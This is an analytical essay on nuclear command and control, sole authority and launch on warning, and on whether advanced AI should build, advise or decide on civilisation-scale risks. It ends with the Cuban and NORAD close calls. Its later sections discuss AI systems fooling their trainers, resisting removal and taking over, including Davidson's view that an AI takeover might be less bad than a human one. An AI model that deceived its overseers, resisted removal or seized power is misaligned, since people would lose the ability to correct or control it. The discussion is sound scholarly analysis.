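# Can human institutions be trusted with technologies that could end civilisation, and what does the answer imply for advanced AI?

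## What is being compared

Nuclear weapons give a few governments the means to kill on a scale that could end civilisation, and engineered pathogens may do the same in future. Ordinary politicians and officials control these weapons through institutions, meaning the offices, rules, organisations and treaties by which people make and carry out collective decisions. Some writers doubt that this arrangement can last long without a disaster, and look to advanced artificial intelligence (AI) for a solution. Others reply that no one has yet shown that AI would do better, or argue that people should make these decisions even if it would.

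If sensors indicate that missiles are flying towards the United States, the president must judge whether the warning is real and whether to fire back. Warnings can be wrong, as a Soviet one was in 1983. *The Nuclear Biscuit*, a virtual-reality simulation from Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, recreates this moment for volunteers. In it, a president has about fifteen minutes to decide whether to launch land-based missiles before the incoming warheads destroy them. The Congressional Research Service's *Authority to Launch Nuclear Forces* (2024), a briefing for the US Congress, cites some analysts' estimates that a real president would have less than ten minutes.

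### From warning to launch

Nuclear command and control consists of the sensors, communications, procedures and people a state uses to detect a nuclear attack and to order or withhold a launch. Bruce Blair's *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (2019) describes, minute by minute, how the American system would run if Russia fired missiles at the United States.

| Minutes after Russian launch | What happens | Who or what acts |
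|---|---|---|
| 1 | Infrared satellites pick up the heat of the rocket engines | Machines |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report no, medium or high confidence in an attack | Officers reading machine data |
| 4–9 | If confidence is medium or high, command centres alert the president and call in advisers | Officers following procedure |
| 9–10 | The head of Strategic Command, which runs US nuclear forces, briefs the president and recommends a response | One officer |
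| 10–15 | Ground radars pick up the missiles in mid-flight, and computers update the likely targets | Machines and officers |
| 10–17 | The president deliberates | One leader |
| 17–20 | The president gives an order, and the Pentagon's command centre checks the president's identity and transmits it | One leader, then duty officers |
| 20–22 | Launch crews verify the order, then target and unlock their missiles | Crews and machines |
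| 22–27 | Land-based missiles leave their silos | Machines |
| 27–30 | Russian warheads begin to explode | |

On this timeline, the president learns of the attack eight to thirteen minutes before having to give an order, and has about seven minutes to think after the briefing. Figures differ mostly because they are measured from different starting points. Missiles from a submarine near the American coast could arrive in half the time, leaving the president far less time to decide.

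The system checks two kinds of sensor against each other. Satellites detect heat from the missiles and radars bounce radio waves off them, so a single fault is less likely to produce false readings from both. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on command and control gives the official term, "dual phenomenology". But the radar reading comes late, and Mackenzie Knight-Boyle (2025) points out in *All the King's Weapons*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists, that a president under pressure might order a launch before the radars had confirmed anything.

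The defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's senior military adviser) and others join the conference of advisers if they can be reached in time. According to Blair, they speak only if the president asks for their views. General Mark Milley, when chairman, told Congress that the post is part of the "chain of communication" but not the chain of command.

A military aide stays near the president with a briefcase called the "football", which contains communications equipment and a book of prepared strike options. A card called the "biscuit" carries a code that proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapon. The unlocking codes come with the launch order, a message of about 150 characters.

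From there, the design makes it hard for any individual to stop the process. For land-based missiles, Knight-Boyle writes, five two-officer crews jointly watch over a squadron of fifty missiles, and each crew "votes" to launch by turning its keys. Two votes are enough, so the missiles would fly even if six of the ten officers refused. Nobody can recall the missiles after launch.

Institutions do most of their work long before a crisis. A president issues guidance on what nuclear weapons should achieve if deterrence fails. The defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs turn the guidance into more specific instructions, planners at Strategic Command match weapons to targets, and lawyers check the resulting options against the law of armed conflict. Planners can also draw up a new option during a crisis, but they only have time for a small one. When an alarm comes, years of collective work have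 produced a short list of options, and one person decides which of them, if any, to use.

### Sole authority and launch on warning

Two features of this system are policies that a government could change.

Sole authority means that one leader may order the use of nuclear weapons without anyone else's consent. In the United States it dates from August 1945, when Harry Truman took control of the atomic bomb from the generals. The National Security Council put it in writing in 1948. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order. John F. Kennedy said in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this power, and that he had it for historical reasons.

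Officers must still refuse an illegal order. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to outright refusal. The value of this safeguard depends heavily on how much time officers have. If a president called the Pentagon when there was no crisis and asked for a nuclear strike, he would face questions. Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that officers should then ask why they were having the conversation at all. They would have little chance to ask if warheads were twenty minutes away.

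Launch on warning is the option of firing before the enemy's warheads land. In an interview with Princeton Alumni Weekly, Blair traced it to the early 1960s, when missiles that could arrive in thirty minutes, or fifteen from a submarine, threatened to destroy the command system before it could respond. Silos are also fixed targets, so their missiles must launch early or risk destruction on the ground. In a book that Knight-Boyle quotes, William Perry, a former defence secretary, and Tom Collina argue that this pushes a president towards launching.

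Defenders of the option reply that the president may still choose to wait, and they think it unlikely that any president would mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack. They also argue that an enemy has less reason to strike if it cannot count on destroying the silos. Erin Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations, notes that current policy allows the president to "ride out" an attack and retaliate with the forces that survive. Submarines at sea make this possible, but the country would have to absorb the first strike.

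This dispute matters to any comparison between people and AI. The fifteen-minute decision is hard partly because people reason badly in a hurry, and partly because governments have chosen to keep the option of launch on warning, which leaves little time to decide. A government that gave up that option would give its leader a different and probably easier task, without using AI.

### Two claims about human judgement

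The first claim in dispute is that ordinary political decision-making is an unsafe way to govern technologies like these. Ronald Reagan came close to making it in his memoirs when, thinking of the six minutes he might have to respond to a blip on a radar screen, he asked, "How could anyone apply reason at a time like that?" The claim also covers leaders who misread their rivals, organisations that hide their mistakes, and treaties that governments abandon. Any particular leader may avoid failure, but the claim is that if fallible people keep making such decisions for long enough, one of the failures will be very large.

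The second claim is that AI must be measured by the standard of human judgement. People on opposite sides of the argument make this claim because they mean different things by it.

In one sense, the standard is a human baseline, which is the measured performance of people on a task, used for comparison with a machine's performance. On this reading, occasional errors don't rule out an AI system, since presidents and generals err too. What matters is how often and how badly each errs. Someone who holds the first claim can accept this version of the second, because a poor human record sets a low standard for AI to meet.

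"People" might mean the president alone, the president with good advisers, or the whole chain from satellite to silo, which already includes a lot of machinery. These would score differently, so it matters which one the machine is compared with. A fair test would also give the machine the same information and the same few minutes, and would count both firing at a false alarm and failing to recognise a real attack as errors.

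In the other sense, people are the rightful deciders, whatever their record. A decision that could kill millions should rest with someone who answers to the public for it, even if a machine scores better. People who hold this view can still object to present arrangements. Knight-Boyle lists, among the objections to sole authority, that it goes against democratic values by putting ultimate power in one person's hands. A critic might want that power to pass to Congress but firmly oppose giving it to a computer.

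The two senses give different answers only if the machine is better than people. Suppose an AI system proved more reliable than any president at telling real attacks from false ones. Someone who treats human performance purely as a yardstick would have a reason to let the system decide. Someone who regards people as the rightful deciders would want the president to hear the system's assessment but still make the decision. Test results can settle whether the system performs better, but not who has the right to decide.

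### Three conclusions about AI

"The case for advanced AI" can mean any of three proposals, and evidence for one of them may do nothing for the others.

One proposal is to build very capable AI soon, because it may reduce other dangers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) advocates this in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best human thinking in nearly every field. Bostrom argues that the world without it is also risky, since people go on dying of disease and old age and civilisation remains exposed to other threats, so the choice is between risky paths. Whether this argument works for nuclear danger depends on how large that danger is, how much AI would reduce it, and how much danger AI would add. One added danger is misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its makers or users did not intend. Poor human judgement increases the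 nuclear danger, but it doesn't show how much AI would reduce that danger or how much it would add. It may even count against building soon, because the same fallible institutions would be managing the AI.

A more modest proposal is to use AI to advise officials. Bostrom also hopes for this, and suggests that an aligned superintelligence could tell people the likely consequences of world-scale decisions. Less capable systems could advise too, and in the launch chain one might help assess sensor data or prepare options. Dumbacher names planning, merging intelligence data and early warning as likely uses of AI in the current American nuclear modernisation. General Anthony Cotton, as head of Strategic Command, said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making". The relevant evidence is whether officials decide better with AI than without it. Even an accurate system could make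 their decisions worse, for instance if a hurried president trusted it too much or ignored it when it was right.

The boldest proposal is to let AI make the decision. Its supporters would have to show that AI does better without human correction, even in situations unlike any it has encountered. They would also have to answer those who believe the decision rightfully belongs to humans, however well AI performs on tests.

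American policy allows AI to give advice about launching nuclear weapons but not to make the decision. The government's 2022 review of nuclear policy promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. In the defence act for 2025, Congress included a policy statement supporting the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out such a decision. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that the agreement came easily because no leader would give up such an important choice, or blindly follow a machine's advice against their own judgement. This prediction may be correct, but it doesn't show that leaders should keep the choice or that they would use it well.

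### Kinds of danger

Judging the proposal to build AI soon means comparing the danger of continuing as we are with the danger of making a change. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits this distinction to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*.

A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. Bostrom gives the example of untreated heart disease, where the chance of dying on any given day is small but the total risk grows over time. The risk of nuclear war accumulates in the same way. If the chance of war is *p* each year, and the years are independent, the chance of at least one war in *n* years is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1 per cent, a figure chosen only to show the arithmetic, that comes to about 10 per cent over a decade and 63 per cent over a century. Better warning systems or a good treaty could lower the yearly chance, and a new arms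 race could raise it.

A transition risk is taken once, when moving from one situation to another. The heart patient's operation is an example. It may kill the patient, but delaying it for a month does not by itself make it more dangerous, and may make it safer if a better surgeon becomes available. The standard example in this literature is the introduction of superintelligent AI. It fits imperfectly because, as Bostrom acknowledges, AI may arrive through many small steps rather than a single launch. AI systems could also remain dangerous after their introduction, which would add a state risk.

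How bad an outcome would be is separate from how the risk of it builds up. An existential catastrophe is an event that kills everyone or permanently destroys humanity's prospects. Bostrom's *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) includes cases in which humanity survives but never recovers, and Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) also counts unrecoverable collapse and permanent dystopia. Philosophers still disagree about the exact definition. Hilary Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe* surveys the candidates, which differ, for example, on whether to measure the loss in potential or in expected value.

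If a family loses a phone holding most of its photographs, relatives may still have the rest, and the collection may grow again. If the phone held the only copies of them all, the collection is gone for good. The philosopher Derek Parfit made a similar point about war, in a passage that Bostrom quotes. Most people think the difference between peace and a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity is greater than the difference between that war and one that kills everyone. Parfit thought the second difference was much greater, because killing everyone would also prevent all later generations from existing.

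Most conceivable nuclear wars would fall short of an existential catastrophe, so the yearly chance of nuclear war is not directly comparable with an estimate of the chance that AI will kill everyone. How much the difference between nuclear war and extinction matters depends on whose interests count. In the 2026 paper, Bostrom considers only people now alive, for whom a war that killed most of humanity would be nearly as bad as one that killed all of it. If future generations also count, the small share of wars from which humanity would never recover could outweigh all the rest.

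## The argument from human failure to advanced AI

The argument from human failure begins with the claim that people cannot hold nuclear weapons safely for long, and concludes that they should develop advanced AI. The argument needs five premises to get from that claim to the conclusion.

1. The danger of nuclear war lasts as long as the weapons do.
2. Human institutions make serious mistakes more often than a danger of that size allows.
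3. Political progress can reduce the danger, but it can also go into reverse.
4. AI that is more capable than people could govern better than they do.
5. AI would remove more danger than it would add.

If all five premises are true, advanced AI lowers the total risk to civilisation. The conclusion does not follow without the last premise, which is easy to leave unstated.

People who argue this way fear that crises such as a financial crash or a failed harvest, which would not end civilisation themselves, could help start a war that turns nuclear. For about twenty-five years after the Cold War, growing trade and contact between the great powers seemed to make such a war less likely. Then Xi Jinping consolidated power, Russia invaded Ukraine, and North Korea built up an arsenal. They think the peaceful trends were real but too fragile to rely on. In their view, a system cleverer than any person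 might predict the results of a policy more accurately and devise settlements that no diplomat would think of, and it would have no nation or family to favour.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, expressed a related hope in an interview with Billy Perrigo (2025), *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AGI and AI in the Military*. He said he would be "very worried about society today" if he did not know that something as transformative as AI was coming, and compared AI to the cavalry. He doubted, for example, that people would act together quickly enough to deal with climate change, and expected the answer to come from new technology that AI would help develop, such as fusion or better batteries.

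Hoping that AI will help develop better batteries, which would make an international agreement less necessary, is more modest than hoping that it will govern. No obvious technology would do the same for nuclear war. Missile defence comes closest, but a state that trusted its defences might be more willing to strike first.

Bostrom's 2026 paper, which likens building superintelligence to risky heart surgery, makes an argument related to the one from human failure and reaches a similar conclusion, but mostly for a different reason. Although he expects the background danger to grow as powerful technologies other than AI appear, his calculation depends mainly on the 170,000 people who die every day, largely of disease and ageing. His case for building superintelligence would be nearly as strong if there were no nuclear weapons.

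### Other remedies for the same failing

Some writers share the low opinion of human judgement and prescribe something other than AI.

In *Unfit for the future*, a summary of their book, the philosophers Julian Savulescu and Ingmar Persson (2012) trace the trouble to evolution. For most of human history, people lived in groups of no more than about 150, with tools that affected only their surroundings, and human moral feelings suit that life. People feel worse about causing harm than about failing to help, care most about the near future and those close to them, and feel little responsibility for damage that a large crowd does together. Billions of people each add an undetectable amount of carbon dioxide to the air, so hardly anyone feels guilty, and a politician who proposes tough measures risks losing the next election. Savulescu and Persson conclude that democracy "is likely to fail" at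 such problems, and that scarcer resources will then make wars more likely.

They also think that harming is easier than helping. In an earlier reply to the bioethicist John Harris, *Getting Moral Enhancement Right*, Persson and Savulescu (2011) point out that almost any driver could kill several people today by steering into a crowd, while few will ever have the chance to save as many. A life depends on many conditions, and removing any one of them can end it. Harris had objected that someone who kills a madman at the controls of a doomsday machine saves the world as quickly as the madman would have destroyed it. Persson and Savulescu answer that the rescue lasts only until the next madman, whereas extinction is permanent.

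Persson and Savulescu's remedy is moral bioenhancement, meaning drugs, genetic changes or devices that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice. They list AI with biological weapons among the technologies that could give many more people the power to destroy life on Earth, and do not propose it as a remedy. They suggest that technological progress has been bad on balance since the invention of world-destroying weapons, and will remain so until people can handle such weapons responsibly. They still want science to continue, because moral bioenhancement depends on it.

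In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom puts less of the blame on moral psychology and more on how the world is organised. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, where most are white (beneficial) and some are grey (moderately harmful or a mixed blessing). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out to be grey, partly because the material for them is hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to build one, a few people in every country would have used them to destroy cities.

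His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing terrible acts, no world body can reliably make states cooperate, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or something equally bad, a threshold well short of extinction. He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

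Bostrom doubts that improving people's motives would be enough. Even doubling people's altruism would prevent disaster only in a narrow range of cases, since anyone tempted by a larger private gain would still go ahead. He looks instead to far stronger policing and global governance. In one scenario, everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, AI picks out suspicious behaviour, and human officers decide how to respond. He also names AI as a possible source of a future black ball.

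By itself, a poor opinion of human institutions could equally lead someone to favour AI, to support moral bioenhancement or a world government, or to want AI kept out of human hands. The choice depends on their premises about what AI would do.

### Testing the premises

Advocates of the argument often say that nuclear disaster must come sooner or later. That is true if the yearly chance of nuclear war never falls below some fixed level above zero, but not necessarily if the chance keeps shrinking. If the chance is 1 per cent this year and drops by a twentieth of its value every year after that, the total chance of war over all future time is only about 18 per cent. The argument therefore needs the premise that progress can reverse, because institutions that kept improving might reduce the danger fast enough to avoid disaster altogether.

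Progress is sometimes lost, but it can also be recovered, and some gains do not depend on goodwill. Bostrom recounts that by the mid-1960s both superpowers had forces that could survive a first strike, many of them in submarines. American war plans had leaned much further towards striking first in a crisis before then, and they changed without either side becoming kinder or wiser.

The claim that institutions make too many mistakes needs a standard for how many are too many. A false alarm does no lasting damage if an officer catches it, so the relevant measure is how often mistakes get past every safeguard. Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Some scholars credit luck, while others dispute how close the world came to war, and the case histories are relevant to this disagreement.

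Savulescu and Persson offer a more general reason to expect bad decisions. Defenders of democracy sometimes appeal to the jury theorem. If each voter has a 51 per cent chance of being right, a majority of 1,001 voters is right about 74 per cent of the time, and a majority of 10,001 about 98 per cent. The theorem also works in reverse. If shared biases lower each voter's chance to 49 per cent, the larger electorate is right only about 2 per cent of the time. But the theorem assumes that voters judge independently, and voters who share a bias or watch the same news do not. They may be right together on one question and wrong together on the next, so the theorem gives no assurance of either success or failure.

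The premise that AI could govern better conflates ability with aims. A system might predict the effects of a naval blockade better than any admiral and still use the prediction to serve whoever controls it. Even with no family or nation of its own, it could favour its owner's. People might also reject its rule as illegitimate, however well it governed.

Astronomers have found no sign of other civilisations, but this is weak evidence about the dangers that AI adds and removes. Some advocates argue that if AI often destroyed its makers, it would survive them and might spread among the stars, where someone could see it. Nuclear war would leave nothing behind, so they think the absence of any sign suggests that nuclear war destroys civilisations more often. However, intelligent life may be very rare to begin with, and an AI that destroyed its makers might not try to spread. The absence of other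 civilisations also cannot show how well ours would handle either technology.

An example with invented figures shows how much depends on this last premise. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance of nuclear catastrophe over some period, and AI would halve it. If nuclear and AI catastrophes were equally bad, building AI would lower the total risk as long as the chance of an AI catastrophe was below about 11 per cent. If we count only existential catastrophes, and one nuclear catastrophe in ten would be existential, that threshold falls to about 1 per cent. Someone who accepts all the argument's claims about human failure could therefore still reject its conclusion if they put the danger from AI at 5 per cent and cared most about existential catastrophes.

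### The same institutions would build the AI

If human institutions are unfit to hold nuclear weapons, they may be unfit to build advanced AI as well. The same kinds of people would decide what to build, when to release it and whose orders it should follow.

Savulescu and Persson acknowledge a version of this difficulty, which they call the "bootstrapping problem". The people who would have to develop and choose moral enhancements are the ones who need them. Alexander Andersson (2014) made this problem the centre of his criticism in *Moral enhancement won't work for the very reason it is claimed to be desirable*. The problem is at least as serious for AI, because a badly built superintelligence would probably harm more people than a badly chosen drug.

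Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, find a similar weakness in attempts to make AI safe. Every safeguard depends somewhere on fallible people, such as the regulators who write the rules or the programmers who write the safety code. They call this "bottlenecking" and think it limits how reliable safeguards can be. They also argue that safety requires fine control, whereas almost any careless use of great power does damage, much as Persson and Savulescu observe that harming is easier than helping. From these points they build a deliberately surprising argument against safety work. If failure is bound to come, safeguards may only delay it until AI is more powerful, just as chalk helps a climber who is bound to fall get higher first. This conclusion, unlike the point about bottlenecking, depends on assuming that failure is certain.

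Hassabis hopes AI will make up for people's failure to act together on climate, but by his own account people must first act together on AI. In February 2025 he told Axios (2025) that rules for AI work only when most nations agree to them, and that agreement was getting harder. When Perrigo asked what kept him awake at night, he named international standards and cooperation, and said he was not sure society was ready for AI with the full range of human abilities.

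The best reply is that keeping nuclear weapons and building AI are different tasks, and institutions that are bad at the first may still be good at the second. Governments have to avoid nuclear war every year, indefinitely. They might need to get AI right only once, with some of the world's best engineers working on it and everyone paying attention.

But rivalry can ruin a one-off task. During the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations showed that it would not. Bostrom imagines that they had instead left a 1 per cent chance of destroying all life, and that settling the question would have taken ten more years. He thinks the project's leaders might have gone ahead anyway, for fear that Germany would get the bomb first.

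The experts' calculations were also sometimes wrong. In 1954 American scientists expected a test called Castle Bravo to yield about six megatons, and eight at most. It yielded fifteen because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute. The surgeon comparison applies only to builders who are free to wait until they have checked their work. To judge how free today's AI companies and governments are to wait, we have to look at their record so far.

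### Adding a danger before removing one

Powerful AI brings its own dangers immediately, but it would help prevent nuclear war only after governments had learned to trust and use it. Until then, people would face the dangers of both AI and nuclear war.

AI might increase the nuclear danger in the meantime. Bostrom imagines a technology that makes missile submarines easy to track. Each side would then fear losing its whole arsenal to a surprise attack, and would have reason to attack first. An AI system that was very good at finding faint patterns in sensor data might make submarines this easy to track, though Bostrom does not say that AI will.

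Bostrom answers that waiting also does harm, as it does for the heart patient. Some critics accept this but would still live with another ten years of nuclear danger if researchers could use the time to make AI safer. At the illustrative rate of 1 per cent a year, that means about a 10 per cent chance of a nuclear war. This would be a terrible risk, but perhaps one worth taking if the delay greatly reduced the chance of extinction. It would not be worth taking if researchers made little progress, or if the least careful developers ignored the pause.

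In *Full speed ahead!* (2026), Olle Häggström objects that Bostrom counts only people now alive, leaving out the future generations whose importance Bostrom's earlier work did much to establish. He adds that Bostrom does not ask whether people want to risk everyone's death for the prospect of a very long life. Häggström expects that most would refuse, and he considers overruling them unacceptable paternalism. He would require the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before anyone built superintelligence.

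Bostrom acknowledges that his analysis covers only living people and leaves the wider analysis to later work. Häggström's demand for majority consent is harder to answer, but it also applies to nuclear arsenals, since no majority ever agreed to let a few leaders hold them. If consent matters as much as Häggström thinks, that is a reason not to build superintelligence without it, and also a reason to change who controls nuclear weapons.

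### Whose faults would the AI have?

People write the text that AI systems learn from and choose what to reward in training. The systems might therefore pick up human prejudice or desire for power, and act on it with more than human ability.

Tom Davidson takes a more hopeful view in Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note that he presents as rough. He argues that evolution rewarded people for being selfish when they could get away with it, and that ordinary life often does the same. AI developers can watch a system far more closely than a society watches its members, and can deliberately reward kindness and honesty. He finds current models nicer, more patient and less selfish than most people.

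He also sees the weak points. Trainers reward a system for appearing nice, which is not quite the same as being nice, and a system cleverer than its trainers might learn to fool them. Developers are also likely to do more of their training on automated tasks such as programming, which reward a system for finishing the job and may give it drives that have little to do with kindness.

Davidson mainly asks whether it would be worse for a human or an AI to seize control of the world. Comparing the average person with the average AI can mislead, because neither is likely to be the one who takes over. An AI that took over would be one whose training had at least partly failed. A person who took over would probably be unusually ruthless and might be vengeful or sadistic, traits Davidson thinks are less likely in an AI.

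He is less sure about AI values than about human ones. If AI systems vary more widely, the few that seize power could be worse than their human counterparts even if AI is better on average. But whether a system seizes power may depend more on its respect for rules and for other people's freedom than on its ultimate goals, so an AI that did so might still have fairly good aims. On balance he leans towards thinking an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one.

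Davidson's comparison supports the argument from human failure less than it may seem to, because he compares two disasters, not AI and an elected president with advisers, a legislature and a fixed term. AI also makes possible the human takeover he has in mind, so a government worried about such a takeover would have reason to be careful about building AI and about who controls it.

Joe Carlsmith's *An even deeper atheism* (2024) starts from the opposite worry. The AI pessimist Eliezer Yudkowsky fears that an AI with slightly wrong values would produce a worthless future if it pursued them with enough power. Two sets of values may agree in everyday cases but lead to very different outcomes at the extremes. For example, someone who wants to maximise happiness and someone who wants only to prevent suffering would both give to charity today. With unlimited power, the first would fill the universe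 with happiness, while the second might prefer it empty.

Carlsmith points out that the second person in this example is human. If small differences in values are fatal when power is unlimited, then most people should distrust one another as much as they distrust AI. He does not fully accept this conclusion, and thinks many people would do much better than a badly aligned machine. But he argues that the problem comes largely from imagining anyone, human or machine, as a dictator over the whole future. People with different values live together partly by relying on laws, incentives and checks and balances, so they do not have to trust one another with absolute power.

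A reader commenting on Carlsmith's essay wrote that ordinary population growth also fills the world with people who do not share one's values, and that this does not usually make life worse. The reader conceded that AI systems might be different if they were warlike or banded together against humans.

Carlsmith warns against taking too much comfort from a balance of power. AI may upset the balance, and competition among AI systems would not make people safer if all the systems were indifferent to human welfare. Still, a reader who finds his argument persuasive should dislike giving one president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons and, for much the same reason, should dislike giving it to an AI.

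### Handing over power for good

Voters can remove a bad government, and dictators eventually die, but a bad decision to hand power to AI might be impossible to undo. A capable system could resist removal, or people could have forgotten how to manage without it.

In *Moral Bioenhancement, Freedom and Reason*, Persson and Savulescu (2016) imagine an extreme case, a computer called the "God Machine" that reads everyone's mind and intervenes only to stop gravely immoral acts such as murder and torture. It makes a would-be murderer change their mind. Harris asked how anyone would regulate or challenge such a machine. Persson and Savulescu reply that an elected assembly could review it and settle borderline cases. But they think some acts, including the killing of innocent people, should stay forbidden forever, and that the machine should stop the assembly's members from voting to change that.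 They do not expect anyone to build the machine soon, if ever, and use it to ask what people find objectionable about it. One answer is that no one could correct its makers if they described a forbidden act badly.

People could also lose control gradually, even if AI systems did what they were told. In a 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, the computer scientist David Duvenaud argued that citizens have influence because governments depend on their work and taxes. He said that if AI did all the work more cheaply, citizens would become a cost, and governments that restricted their freedoms might outcompete those that did not. Perrigo raised a similar worry with Hassabis, who replied that democracy has its own problems and that something better might replace it.

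Defenders of AI can fairly answer that nuclear war is irreversible too, at least for its victims, and that some human regimes are very hard to remove. Bostrom's favoured remedy carries the same danger. He warns that it could be "game over for political progress" if a harmful ideology captured a world government. A government might also give AI limited powers for a fixed term and keep the means to withdraw them. But Duvenaud's point suggests that those means could become useless if citizens no longer had any leverage over the officials meant to use them. The fear of permanent mistakes is therefore a stronger argument against giving AI final authority than against a system that officials consult and can switch off.

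### Better institutions as a way out

Some critics agree that present institutions are inadequate but would try to improve them directly. They suggest new voting methods, or governments that rely partly on prediction markets, where people bet on future events and the prices serve as forecasts. They concede that these reforms would be hard and might come too late if advanced AI arrives soon.

More familiar reforms, such as ending sole authority or launch on warning, would not require any new invention. Bostrom's version of global governance goes much further. It would order the dismantling of all nuclear weapons, and inspectors would make sure nobody rebuilt them. That would take more cooperation than states have ever achieved.

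Advocates of AI can reasonably object that eighty years of reform efforts have not eliminated nuclear weapons, but where the obstacle is political will, AI would face it too. A state that would not give up launch on warning because it distrusted its rivals would hardly give control of its missiles to an AI system those rivals had helped design. AI could help more where governments want an agreement but don't know how to verify that the other side is complying.

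### Building, advising or deciding

Of the three proposals, the argument gives the least support to letting AI decide. Human failure means there could be a better decision-maker, but it does not show that AI would be one. The fear of an irreversible handover applies fully to this proposal, as does Carlsmith's case against trusting anyone with unchecked power.

The argument from human failure succeeds against anyone who treats the present as safe and rejects AI for carrying any risk at all. It supports building superintelligence soon only if further conditions hold. Advocates must still weigh the danger of the present situation against the danger of AI, and show that waiting would not make AI much safer.

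Using AI as an adviser requires far weaker assumptions. The system would not have to be superintelligent or govern anyone, and officials could ignore or replace it. Even Davidson, who expects AI to make fewer stupid mistakes than people, grants that a human who followed AI advice could do as well as the AI on the hardest problems. But advice removes less danger than we would expect from the original argument, since a leader determined to go to war can disregard it.

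## Nuclear close calls and their causes

A close call is an incident that brought nuclear weapons nearer than usual to use, by accident, error or decision. Historians have reconstructed five in enough detail to show how each began and ended. Many of the documents come from the National Security Archive, a Washington research group that presses governments to declassify records and publishes what it obtains.

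### Cuba, 1962

In the autumn of 1962 the Soviet Union secretly shipped nuclear missiles to Cuba. President Kennedy blockaded the island, and American forces prepared to invade it. According to the National Security Archive's *Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022), Soviet nuclear warheads were in Cuba from 4 October to 1 December, and American intelligence never detected them. An invading army could have met nuclear weapons that its commanders did not know about. The crisis eased on 28 October, when the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the weapons. In return Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

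The most dangerous moment may have come aboard a submarine the night before. Four Soviet diesel submarines had sailed for Cuba, each carrying one nuclear torpedo. The National Security Archive (2012) describes extreme heat and failing equipment on board. American ships and aircraft hunted the submarines and dropped practice depth charges to signal them to surface.

One of them, B-59, surfaced on the night of 27 October to recharge its batteries. The National Security Archive (2022) has translated the only known public account by Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, who was on the conning tower with the captain, Valentin Savitsky. According to Arkhipov, aircraft passed 20 to 30 metres overhead, shone searchlights and fired past the boat, while destroyers cut across its path. The lights blinded Savitsky, who could not understand what was happening.

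Ryurik Ketov, the captain of another submarine in the group, gave the rest of the account in a 2012 interview. Savitsky believed that war had begun, called for an urgent dive and told the crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment blocked the narrow stairway, so Savitsky could not get below quickly. Arkhipov saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking, and called the captain back. The order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

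In an older version, the argument takes place before the submarine surfaced. In *Papers*, a 2002 press report in the Lawrence Journal-World, Arkhipov tells Savitsky that the rules allow him to fire only if the hull has ruptured, and Savitsky gives way. The National Interest's *A Hidden Russian Submarine Almost Killed Millions during the Cuban Missile Crisis* adds that the approval of two officers would normally have been enough, and that Arkhipov had a say only because he happened to be on board. A rule stops Savitsky from firing in this version, whereas a blocked stairway and a colleague with a clearer view stop him in the other.

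Neither version rests on a first-hand account of the order. Savitsky died without speaking publicly about it. Arkhipov discussed the incident in 1997, but he left out his own part and mentioned nuclear weapons only when quoting a newspaper headline. He did say that a captain in that position might have dived by instinct, and that once underwater nobody would have asked whether the aircraft had been aiming at the boat. The Archive takes this as implicit confirmation. Ketov and the other men who reported the order were not on the tower. There is therefore good evidence that the captain was frightened and had a nuclear torpedo, but only second-hand evidence that he ordered its use.

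### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint American and Canadian headquarters in Colorado, collects warnings of missile attack. On 9 November 1979 its screens showed a massive Soviet launch. The same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, and at the Pentagon. Ten fighters took off, as did the president's airborne command post, though he was not on board.

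William Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), a packet of White House staff memoranda, contains the official explanation. In it, Defence Secretary Harold Brown tells President Jimmy Carter that a test scenario had entered the live warning display. The screens showed more than 200 missiles coming from submarines, but the radars that should have detected them were working normally and showed none, and the satellites showed no launches. Officers noticed such contradictions within a minute, and in less than six minutes duty officers on a conference call had judged the attack false.

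Brown concluded that "the systems worked as designed", but other accounts are less comforting. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded that an attack was under way eight minutes after 1,400 missiles appeared on the screens. Brown told Carter that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force, whereas the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, says missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. Brown had an obvious interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing within two weeks of the event and had the military's records.

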